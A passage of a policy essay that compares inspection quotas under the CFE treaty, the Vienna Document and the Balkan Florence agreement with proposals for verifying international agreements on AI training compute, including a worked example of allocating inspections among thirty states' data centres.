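Yugoslavia, Croatia and Bosnia as a whole could hold weapons in a ratio of 5:2:2, and within Bosnia the Federation could hold twice as many as Republika Srpska. CFE set equal totals for the two sides, whereas these ceilings allowed one side to hold more, by a fixed ratio. The negotiators copied CFE's definitions but counted artillery from a calibre of 75 millimetres instead of 100, to suit the weapons these armies had. They set no separate limits for border areas.

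Later changes were simple because each ceiling belonged to a single party rather than a group. When Bosnia merged its armies in 2005, the two entities' tank limits became one limit of 410. After Montenegro became independent, it and Serbia divided Yugoslavia's limit of 1,025 tanks, with 77 for Montenegro and 948 for Serbia, much as the Soviet successor states had divided a fixed total at Tashkent.

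The parties got below their ceilings by November 1997. They have since scrapped older weapons voluntarily, and the total destroyed exceeds 10,000. Inspectors made 129 visits to check reductions. They also carried out at least 817 inspections of military units and storage sites between 1997 and 2023, an average of 30 a year.

Each party must open 15 per cent of its objects to inspection every year, the same rate as in CFE's permanent phase. The parties round the result up, whereas the American reading of CFE favoured rounding down. This matters for small armies, because a party with eight objects has its quota of 1.2 raised to two inspections instead of cut to one, so a quarter of its sites receive a visit. As under CFE, the host can refuse only inspections of undeclared sites. The quotas shrank with the armies, and the parties planned only 13 inspections for 2024.

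The parties to the Balkan agreement jointly decide each year how many inspections each state will send to each of the others, and the quotas are reciprocal. Unlike the NATO members of Open Skies, Croatia and Montenegro kept inspecting each other after both joined the alliance. They had reason to continue because stopping would have weakened an agreement that also covered Serbia and Bosnia.

### Outside help and the handover of 2014

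The Dayton agreement called for the OSCE to help with both the negotiations and the verification. The OSCE's chairman appointed a Personal Representative, who chaired the talks and then helped the parties clear up ambiguities and reach agreement. He also sent OSCE assistants on the inspections. Djokic writes that in the early years, before the armies trusted one another, these assistants acted as independent arbiters of what the agreement meant.

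An OSCE assistant belonged to neither the inspecting party nor the host. CFE had no equivalent, because even its guest inspectors belonged to a team led by the inspecting state. The parties still did the inspecting themselves, without an inspectorate, but a neutral person at the site could settle small disagreements before they reached the governments.

France, Germany, Italy, Russia, Britain and the United States, known as the Contact Group, had worked to end the war and oversaw the agreement. They supported training, at first at the NATO school in Oberammergau, Germany. Since 2001 RACVIAC, a regional centre for security cooperation, has run yearly courses in which inspectors from all the parties train together. After a first test flight over Bosnia in June 1997, Germany also offered its Open Skies aircraft for test flights over the region, as IFSH reported at the time.

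Yugoslavia suspended the agreement in spring 1999, during NATO's air campaign against the country, and resumed it soon afterwards. Between 2011 and 2015 the OSCE handed responsibility for the agreement to the parties. An amendment signed in 2014 abolished the post of Personal Representative and turned the assistants into guest observers with a passive role. The Conflict Prevention Centre still keeps the records and supports the meetings. Foreign interest remains high, with 20 OSCE states and the centre offering 54 observers for the 13 inspections planned in 2024.

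The parties now resolve problems themselves. Officials from their verification agencies and foreign ministries meet first in a working group, then decide by consensus in a commission that meets twice a year. Many have known one another for a decade or more. The people Djokic interviewed said the work has been smooth, although one suggestion was that the parties simply drop items they cannot agree on.

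The parties to the Balkan agreement don't agree on whether armed drones count as combat aircraft. Serbia has armed drones, and Croatia ordered some in 2024. In March 2023 a Serbian newspaper insinuated that NATO was using Croatia to restrict Serbia's drones through the agreement. The agreement also mostly leaves out the armoured vehicles that Bosnia's police forces have been buying.

In the OSCE's *Joint statement of the States Parties* (2026), issued for the thirtieth anniversary, the four governments credited the agreement with an "exceptional contribution" to the military balance. A month later the Bosnian military analyst Antonio Prlenda argued in Slobodna Bosna's *VOJNI ANALITIČAR ANTONIO PRLENDA ZA 'SB'* (2026) that this balance was deteriorating because governments were bypassing arms control. Both could be right, since every party is well below its ceilings and can buy new weapons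 without exceeding them. Djokic attributes the low holdings partly to small defence budgets and finds that the trust among inspectors has not spread to politicians or the public. She thinks this isolation has protected the inspections from nationalist politics but limited what they can do to prevent a conflict.

### Comparing the three systems

| | CFE | Vienna Document | Florence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
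| Who chooses the inspector | Each group divides inspections among its members | The first government to ask gets the place | All the parties agree on a yearly distribution |
| What prevents duplication | NATO's timetable and shared database | Nothing in the document, though NATO coordinates its own members | The yearly distribution |
| Who helps states with little capacity | Allies, and from 1993 NATO for eastern states too | Other states, through joint teams | The OSCE, the Contact Group and RACVIAC |
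| Who calms disputes | A consultative body that decides by consensus | Consultations among the members | The Personal Representative until 2014, then the parties |

The quota race suggests that a passive quota is not enough when many states want to inspect the same host. But the race resulted both from the lack of any division of the quota among the inspecting states and from the limit of three inspections a year. Under CFE, an army with 400 objects had to accept up to 60 inspections a year, so even uncoordinated inspectors would have had some left for the summer. A committee could not have satisfied dozens of governments with three inspections in Russia, but it could have spread them over the year, which required an agreed schedule more than an alliance.

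The Florence agreement is better evidence that states can divide inspections without blocs, because its parties had recently been at war and had no common command. Any of them could have blocked the yearly distribution, as Georgia did under Open Skies, but Djokic reports no such interruption, even as relations worsened after 2014. However, four parties make only 12 possible pairs of inspector and host, compared with 870 among thirty states. With 13 inspections a year, officials can plan every visit in one meeting and easily see if two teams are about to cover the same site, so it is hard to tell whether thirty governments could do the same.

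Florence also shows that a weak state need not rely on an ally for help, since the inspectors there learned from outsiders who had no inspection quota of their own to protect. Providing such help on a larger scale would take many people. At four observers per inspection, roughly the number offered in 2024, the 429 inspections that CFE states made in one 120-day period would have needed more than 1,700 observer places. The joint visits to Ukraine in 2014 required fewer people from each participating state, because several states could share one team, but they depended on a willing host.

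On 20 April 2008 an aircraft shot down a Georgian drone over Abkhazia, and Georgia used the Vienna Document to call a meeting of all the OSCE states. Experts from the United States, the Baltic states and the United Nations observer mission concluded that a Russian fighter had probably fired the missile. Russia said it had not received the relevant evidence and refused to discuss the matter further until it did. The Personal Representative in the Balkans could not impose a ruling in disputes either, but the parties he dealt with were small states watched by six powers that had helped to end their war. Nobody had similar influence over Russia, so his success is weak evidence that a mediator could have saved the CFE treaty. It is stronger evidence that a mediator can be temporary, since the Balkan parties have kept inspecting one another for more than a decade without one.

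## AI verification proposals: what would be inspected and who would inspect it

Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). They have written much less about which states would send the inspectors, and none of the main proposals allocates inspections by quota the way the CFE and Open Skies treaties did.

### What an agreement might limit

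Developers create an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips may work for months to adjust the model's internal settings. The number of arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, based on that number, meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than it took to train models near the frontier as of August 2025, and requires inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

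Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses computation as a stand-in because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to make safety itself the criterion.

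A treaty could also limit who holds advanced chips. Under the MIRI draft, a group of connected chips may stay outside declared facilities only if it is no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to move more powerful groups into declared facilities and register the chips' location, type and number. It would then update the register at least every 90 days, whereas CFE states exchanged full lists once a year.

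Other rules could cover how companies and governments use AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as testing models for dangerous abilities before wide release, or restricting models built for military purposes. Inspectors would have to do much the same work under any of these rules, establishing which models, data and code had run on the chips and then testing them.

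The proposals differ most on the smallest site inspectors should cover. Baker and colleagues deal only with thousands of chips running for months, which would leave most computing uninspected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will learn to spread a training run over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would need access to small sites too. The MIRI limit of 16 chips is lower still and would cover far more sites than a limit of several thousand.

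### How a data centre differs from a tank depot

A register of chips resembles a CFE data exchange, and inspectors could check it similarly, by visiting a building and comparing serial numbers with the list. But CFE limited the possession of tanks, so inspectors mostly needed a correct count. The same chips can be used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions, and their appearance afterwards doesn't show which they were used for.

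Inspectors would also have very little time to catch a violation. On the assumptions in the MIRI draft, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them, at the same efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. A data centre could therefore break the limit overnight, whereas an army's illegal tanks would probably still be at the same depot months later.

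Occasional visits are therefore not enough, and inspectors would need records of what the chips had computed. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks:

1. The computations that a state declares really took place as described.
2. Those computations obeyed the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

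A cheating state would cheat in whatever way was easiest to hide, so the chance of detection depends largely on the weakest of the four checks. The CFE treaty had the same problem with tanks kept away from declared sites.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which should eventually cover all four checks. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. Inspectors could, for example, rerun part of a declared training run on a computer they trust, then use power readings to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little preparation, but a government might defeat whistleblowing and interviews by choosing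 loyal staff. States could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

The records would contain what companies and governments most want to protect, including the models themselves. Under the CFE treaty, a host could shroud sensitive equipment, and the inspectors then had to accept its word or record a doubt. Harack and colleagues describe a way to test secret material without showing it to anyone. While the chips run, the data centre produces short codes that can later prove a file is genuine without revealing its contents. The inspected state then takes the file to a neutral data centre, which both sides have checked and guard together. Software there tests the file against the rules and releases only the result.

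Human inspectors are harder to fit into such a system, because nobody can wipe a person's memory. Harack and colleagues suggest that, in an extreme case, inspectors who examined a secret model might have to live in an isolated facility for years. They doubt that this would usually be workable.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections of data centres, chip factories and chip stores as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a hidden data centre with about 10,000 H100s by its size and power use. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

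States may be no more willing to disclose where their data centres are than to let inspectors in. But Baker and colleagues, citing Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk that this would make the bases easier to attack.

### Two powers, an inspectorate or a mixture

*If you can't trust then verify*, an online forum post, describes checks between two rivals. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) both call for an inspectorate. The MIRI draft combines national inspectors with a joint technical body.

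| Proposal | Design | Who would inspect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If you can't trust then verify* | Bilateral | Each side, at the other's sites | Rivals can accept physical inspection but are unlikely to trust the same chips |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Inspectorate | A new body modelled on the OPCW | Many mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and neutral findings are harder to dismiss as political |
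| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Inspectorate | An International AI Agency, at the largest sites only | The IAEA's methods are the gold standard in arms control |
| Scher and colleagues | Mixed | American and Chinese inspectors, and other states through the technical body | The two leading powers will insist on checking for themselves |
| Harack and colleagues | Left open | Depends on the agreement | An institution helps most when three or more states need complicated procedures |
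| Baker and colleagues | Left open | A government body or a third party | The proposal concerns methods, not organisations |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their case on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. The three researchers treat this as a strong precedent for an AI inspectorate, but multilateral treaties did without an institution's inspectors slightly more than half the time. Many states can also coordinate mutual inspections, as they did under CFE, although NATO's committee did much of the organising.

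Their argument about equipment is more convincing. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other, because a permanent body can keep cameras, seals and sensors running. A data centre can break a limit in hours, so that kind of monitoring matters more there than a visit every few months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on continuous data about electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when the data looked odd or a state asked. Unusual data could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments have tended not to demand one when the suspect had a powerful patron.

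Inspectors would be hard to recruit under any design. The IAEA and the OPCW pay inspectors between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would need one group of such engineers, whereas under reciprocal inspection, every state that wanted to use its inspection rights would have to find its own or join another state's team.

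*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an agency that could rely on simpler visits. Its inspectors might examine a few randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. This resembles the CFE's inspection of a sample of declared sites, except that the sample would be drawn from within a single building.

### Which states would inspect under the MIRI draft

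The MIRI draft is open to all states but gives the United States and China special powers. They are the first members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and appoints the head of the technical body. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. A Brazilian company would therefore need approval from both inspectors, but Brazil would have no right to approve runs in the United States or China.

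Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers and that the rules are easier to change quickly if few governments have to consent. They expect most other countries to join in return for security and access to chips, or under pressure from sanctions.

Other states could do some of the inspecting, because the draft makes declared chips "subject to monitoring by the Parties", coordinated by the technical body. But it does not specify how many visits each country may make, or to which countries, as CFE and Open Skies did with active quotas. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, and the other members have no equivalent right.

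The closest thing to a passive quota is a rule that no state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Any state may request one if it has credible information about a suspected site. If the council agrees, the host must grant access within 24 hours to inspectors whom both states have approved.

Like the Stockholm limit of three, the number is the same for every state, whether it has hundreds of data centres or one. It protects the United States and China less than their veto does, because the council decides by consensus and either could block an inspection of its own territory. Every CFE host could also refuse challenge inspections, but under the draft only council members could. If the United States or China vetoed an inspection, the other would still have its own intelligence and the continuous monitoring of declared sites. A smaller state that suspected one of them would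 have fewer alternatives.

Harack and colleagues briefly mention "peer certification", an option closer to CFE in which states would send groups of experts to check one another's compliance. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already evaluate each other in much the same way. Harack and colleagues do not discuss how to divide the visits.

### What the proposals take from CFE and Open Skies

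AI verification researchers draw mostly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft cites INF, START, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA at length. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that perhaps the closest precedent is START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues mention CFE in one sentence of an appendix on related work.

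*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) gives Open Skies more attention. It scores the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START scored 59 and INF 54. Open Skies scored 36, above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons, because states could not refuse flights and the flights gave deep access. The paper finds that multilateral treaties generally have weaker verification than bilateral ones, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. It attributes this to politics, since the United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar means of carrying them out.

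The score combines six features, including the number of verification methods, the depth of access and the independence of the inspectors. None of them measures how many inspections a state must accept or how the other states divide those inspections among themselves. Open Skies would presumably have scored the same with every quota halved, although its members would have seen much less.

The 2024 survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements* left the distribution of power between nations to future work. Later proposals have specified how power would be distributed under an inspectorate or between two leading powers, but not among thirty states that inspect one another.

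Technical research alone could not determine the size of an inspection quota. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes how the two sides in the nuclear test ban talks disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side's number reflected how much doubt its government would tolerate. They never agreed on a number, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

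### Sovereignty and distrust of the two powers

Governments may object that an international inspectorate would take too much control from them. Scher and colleagues keep much of the verification national partly for this reason. They want to give each power enough assurance while "sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy" and without interfering in its intelligence work. According to Harack and colleagues, inspected states will probably prefer that foreigners check their domestic regulators instead of their data centres, which would help "protect their most prized secrets".

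The fear of spying is reasonable. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War, and an inspector who learned how to copy a leading AI model would gain more than one who learned how many tanks a regiment had. But this fear applies to foreign inspectors of any kind. An American company would hardly feel safer with a Chinese official in its data centre than with an employee of an international agency. Under national inspection, a government keeps the right to look for itself and reach its own verdict, which the NATO allies also valued when they rejected a joint verification staff for CFE.

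Smaller states have reason to distrust a system in which the two leading powers do most of the checking, because both powers would benefit from keeping other countries behind in AI, and a third state would have to take their word that neither was cheating. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) credits the IAEA model with spreading oversight "beyond any single national actor". It also describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an International AI Agency that the United Nations would convene, with American and Chinese negotiators aiming to set up a first version by 2028. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests a compromise in which all regions have a voice but the leading AI states get permanent seats or extra votes.

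That compromise would give smaller states a say in decisions, but not necessarily the right to inspect American or Chinese data centres. The European members of CFE also resented how much the two superpowers settled between themselves, but they had their own inspection rights once the treaty took effect.

### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not publicly accepted inspections. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, leaving chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced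 a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of talks on AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Both said the talks were for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by the end of November. Neither quoted passage sets a limit on AI or provides for inspections.

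If the dialogue ever led to limits, limits on data centres would be easier to check than limits on AI in weapons. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for data centres after five years of serious effort, but expect only limited verification of AI in weapons.

Export controls may provide an earlier test of some inspection methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking the location of exported chips by remote video, or by a live video tour in which an auditor tells the data centre's staff where to point the camera. The same methods could later help verify an international agreement. But export checks would be one-sided, because American officials could learn whether a foreign data centre had the chips it was supposed to have without showing anyone their own.

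## A quota system for AI data centres, worked through with numbers

This invented example applies the CFE rules to AI. Thirty states declare a total of 160 large AI data centres. State A has 60, state B has 40, eight medium-sized states have five each and twenty small states have one each. Every year, each state must accept inspections at 15 per cent of its sites, CFE's permanent rate, with a minimum of one.

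| States | Sites each | Inspections each, per year | Inspections in total | Chance that a given site receives a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 9 | 9 | 15% |
| B | 40 | 6 | 6 | 15% |
| Eight medium-sized states | 5 | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| Twenty small states | 1 | 1 | 20 | 100% |
| **All thirty states** | | | **43** | |

Inspectors would make 43 visits a year. If every state inspected every other state once, they would make 870.

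Most of the 43 visits would go to the wrong places. The twenty small states have an eighth of the sites but receive almost half of the inspections. A small state that breaks the rules at its only site is certain to get a visit there, but if A breaks them at one of its 60 sites, the chance of a visit to that site is 15 per cent. If A breaks the rules at five sites, nine random visits have about a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, by the same formula as for CFE. Inspectors would therefore give the least coverage to the two states most able to build dangerous AI.

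CFE had the same minimum of one inspection, but it had little effect. On the 1991 figures, 15 per cent of about 3,400 objects came to more than 500 inspections, and only a few states with very small armies needed the minimum. In the AI example, the minimum accounts for 28 of the 43 visits.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) points out that inspections also work by exposing potential violators to the risk of discovery, so even a modest chance of detection can deter them. How strongly it deters them depends on what they stand to gain. An army gained little from a few dozen extra tanks, but a government that expects a decisive lead from one secret training run might accept a 15 per cent risk of being caught.

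Visits to A and B would also be scarce. Under CFE, no state had to accept more than half its quota from the same inspecting state. B could therefore make up to four of the nine visits to A, and A could make three of the six to B. If both did so, the other 28 states would share the remaining eight visits a year, or one each every three and a half years. Those states would have plenty of chances to inspect one another, but few would want to, much as NATO members had little use for flights over Spain.

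### Weighting the quota by computing power

The quotas could depend on computing power instead, much as NATO once wanted CFE quotas to depend partly on the number of weapons. Suppose that A has 70 per cent of the declared computing power, B has 15 per cent, the medium-sized states share 12 per cent and the small states share 3 per cent. The table divides the same 43 inspections in three ways:

| | By number of sites, minimum of one | By computing power alone | Mixed rule |
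|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of A | 9 | 30 | 24 |
| Inspections of B | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Inspections of the eight medium-sized states | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Inspections of the twenty small states | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of finding a violation at one site in A | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of finding any of five violating sites in A | 57% | 97% | 93% |
| Chance that a small state's site receives a visit | 100% | 5% | 25% |

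Weighting by computing power alone gives small states too few inspections. Each could expect one visit in twenty years, so a developer looking for somewhere to do banned work could choose one of them. The mixed rule avoids this by picking five of the twenty small states at random for inspection each year. It keeps one visit a year for each medium-sized state and inspections of 15 per cent of B's sites, and assigns the remaining inspections to A.

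A would probably object, because it would have to accept four times as many inspections as B and nearly three times as many as under the simple count. Its best reason to agree is that it has almost five times B's computing power, so treating every chip equally means more inspections for A. The other 28 states would have good reason to support the change. Even if A and B used every visit they could make to each other, 15 would be left for the others, so each could lead one about every two years.

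Weighting also removes an easy way to lower a quota. Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks large AI sites, counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator and stand close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. Any treaty would need some such rule, and a state could exploit it by merging sites, as CFE states could by merging battalions. If A regrouped its 60 sites into 40, a quota based on the number of sites would fall from nine to six, even though A had as many chips as before. A quota based on computing power would not change. A could still declare fewer chips than it had, but inspectors can check the declaration by counting them.

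Inspectors could also use size to choose sites within a country. According to Epoch AI, the largest of its 99 sites, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of power for computing, while some sites have less than 50. Visits to the five largest would cover about 28 per cent of the power capacity at all 99, compared with about 5 per cent on average for five random visits. With 24 inspections in A, teams could visit the five largest sites every year and draw the other 19 at random from the remaining 55. Each smaller site would have a 35 per cent chance of a visit.

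Neither A nor B would let the other draw the sample. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a way to draw one at random without trusting any one participant. Its calculations also show that the size of the list has little effect on detection when the percentage sampled stays the same. A 10 per cent sample has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten bad items in a list of 100, and a 65 per cent chance in a list of 10,000. However, the first sample takes ten inspections and the second takes a thousand.

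### How realistic the inputs are

The figure of 160 sites is plausible for the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a likely range of 30 to 79 per cent. If the missing sites were as large on average as the 99 it lists, the world would have about 215, with a range of 125 to 330. The missing sites are probably smaller, and so more numerous than this assumes. Some of the 99 are still under construction.

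A treaty that covered smaller sites would need many more inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 chips. Inspecting 15 per cent of 10,000 sites each year would take 1,500 visits, about half the number of field activities the IAEA carried out in 2024.

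Thirty is close to the real number of states with specialised AI data centres. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports an Oxford study that found them in only 32 countries. The study used the customer websites of nine leading cloud companies, so it could have missed sites that do not sell computing to the public.

The division of sites is less realistic. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, whereas A has only 60 of the 160 sites. If A had 120, its quota under the simple count would double to 18, but each site would still have only a 15 per cent chance of a visit. The shares of computing power are closer to reality. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth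 of the world's AI computing power, some of it rented from data centres abroad.

China's quota would depend on its number of sites, which nobody outside China can check well. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's data from September 2026, shows only three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building. Epoch AI relies heavily on building and air-quality permits, which American local governments often publish online. Other states could therefore check an American declaration against public records far more easily than a Chinese one.

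States would have to negotiate the unit of measurement separately. Epoch AI converts different chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match their performance on one kind of arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much computing power but uses only about seven times as much electricity. A quota based on electricity would therefore give the Chinese site much more weight than one based on computing power, and governments would disagree about which to use. CFE negotiators had similar arguments over which guns to count.

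Any list would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so it more than triples in a year. Some of the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. CFE's yearly exchange of lists would be much too slow. Even with the MIRI draft's update every 90 days, the record could grow by about a third between lists.

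### Training runs and yearly visits

Yearly inspections could easily miss a training run, because a developer could begin and finish even the longest worthwhile run between two visits. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods. It also finds that the time developers spend training leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, the longest runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

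The chance of catching a run in progress depends on its length as well as on the quota. If a visit can detect a violation only while it is happening, and visits fall at random times, the figures for a single site in A are:

| Length of the banned run | 9 inspections a year | 24 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4% | 10% |
| Nine months | 11% | 30% |
| Any length, if reliable records survive | 15% | 40% |

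The last row shows that complete records matter more than a larger quota, because they let one visit cover everything the chips did since the previous visit. Without them, A has a nine-in-ten chance of hiding a three-month run even with 24 inspections, and a violation lasting a few hours would almost certainly go undetected.

Late detection is also worse for AI than for tanks. A state caught with too many tanks can scrap them in front of inspectors, but a developer caught a year after training a banned model may have copied it to many places, and nobody can prove that the developer has deleted every copy.

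A further problem is that once inspectors have left a state with a quota of one inspection a year, the host knows that nobody will return until January, just as hosts did after the early rush for Vienna Document inspections. A monthly lottery would prevent this. If a small state had a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month, it would still average one a year, but a visit in February would not rule out another in March. However, it would have no visit at all in about 35 per cent of years.

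The MIRI draft requires continuous verification at every declared site instead of a sample. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body adapt its methods to each site's sensitivity. If those methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices would continually check that they stayed off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of everything that passes through a data centre's gates as highly feasible and less than two years away, since most sites already have fences and cameras. A quota would then apply to the visits people make to check that the monitoring equipment still works.

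### What inspectors could see

Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so the most promising solution is to keep a record at the data centre that the operator cannot alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the data centre's connection to the outside world that would time-stamp all traffic and store a short code calculated from it. If inspectors later asked about a particular week, the operator would have to show that the work it had declared matched the stored codes.

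Inspectors would then work much more like a CFE team. They could check that the seals were intact, that the number of chips matched the register and that no second cable bypassed the device. These checks suit two-day visits to a sample of sites.

The device is still a schematic design, however, and it would have to account for a great deal of computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that companies use more computing on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never release than on the final run that produces a named model. Inspectors therefore could not look for one enormous run and treat the rest as harmless.

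In November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western researchers described three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, that could complement one another. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) add in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Until some of these mechanisms work reliably, a quota system could verify limits on owning chips but not on using them.

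### Commercial and military secrets

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that any measure that gives one state more assurance may also reveal something valuable about the other. Better AI makes this problem worse because an inspecting government can use it to infer more from the same records. An electricity log that looks harmless today might show a rival next year how a company trains its models.

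Quotas reduce how often foreign inspectors enter a building. With nine inspections a year, each of A's 60 sites would receive a team about once every seven years. With 24, each site would receive one every two and a half years on average, and the five largest would receive one every year. The weighting that makes inspection more useful would also send inspectors most often to the sites with the most valuable secrets.

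Sharing results among thirty governments would add to the risk. Under Open Skies every party could obtain the pictures, and nobody could stop a government from passing them to an ally outside the treaty. For AI, it would be safer to circulate only the outcome of each check, such as whether the chips and codes matched, and to keep the underlying records in the host country. But then a state that had not taken part in a check could not examine the evidence for itself, and being able to do so was one of the main attractions of Open Skies. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would make it easier to protect the records while letting other states verify the results, if all thirty states trusted it. They designed it for no particular number of states, and every additional government would want its own experts to check the building.

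### Sites that nobody declared

Random visits to declared sites cannot find hidden ones, but satellites can reveal the largest. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which a computer program examining satellite images of known data centres recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

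These results assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Epoch AI has found that some standard Amazon buildings, which can house tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite imagery alongside other methods.

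Sales records provide another check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site, but it is nearly as many chips as the biggest declared sites have.

Challenge inspections would have to cover what remains, but CFE is a poor model for them. It capped them at 23 per cent of the number of inspections of declared sites. Under the mixed rule, that cap would allow five a year in A and only one in B. The cap would also reward concealment, because a state that hid half its computing power would owe fewer ordinary inspections and therefore face fewer challenge inspections. A fixed number for every large state, like the MIRI draft's limit of 20, avoids this.

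States could also inspect new data centres during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest copying an IAEA practice in which inspectors compare a facility with its design. In a data centre, inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

### Data centres that belong to foreign companies

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. CFE covered a similar situation in Germany, where an inspection of an American brigade counted against the American quota.

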